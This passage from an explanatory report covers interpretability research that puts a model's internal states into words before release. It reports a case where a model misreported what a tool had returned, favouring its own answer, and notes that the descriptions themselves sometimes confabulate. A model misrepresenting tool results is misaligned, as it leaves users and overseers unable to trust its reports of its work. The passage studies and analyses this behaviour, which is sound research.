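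The model's answer was correct, but it misreported what the tool had returned. A similar preference for its own answer could cause a factual error when the tool is right and the model is wrong. Deception and incorrectness appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive.

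The descriptions themselves contain confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the start. A description suggesting that a model knows its answer is wrong therefore needs support from another method.

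Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to investigate a model before its release, not to catch factual errors in its replies to users. The earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku investigated how that model works. Neither study shows that a laboratory uses internal signals to reduce factual errors in a deployed chatbot.
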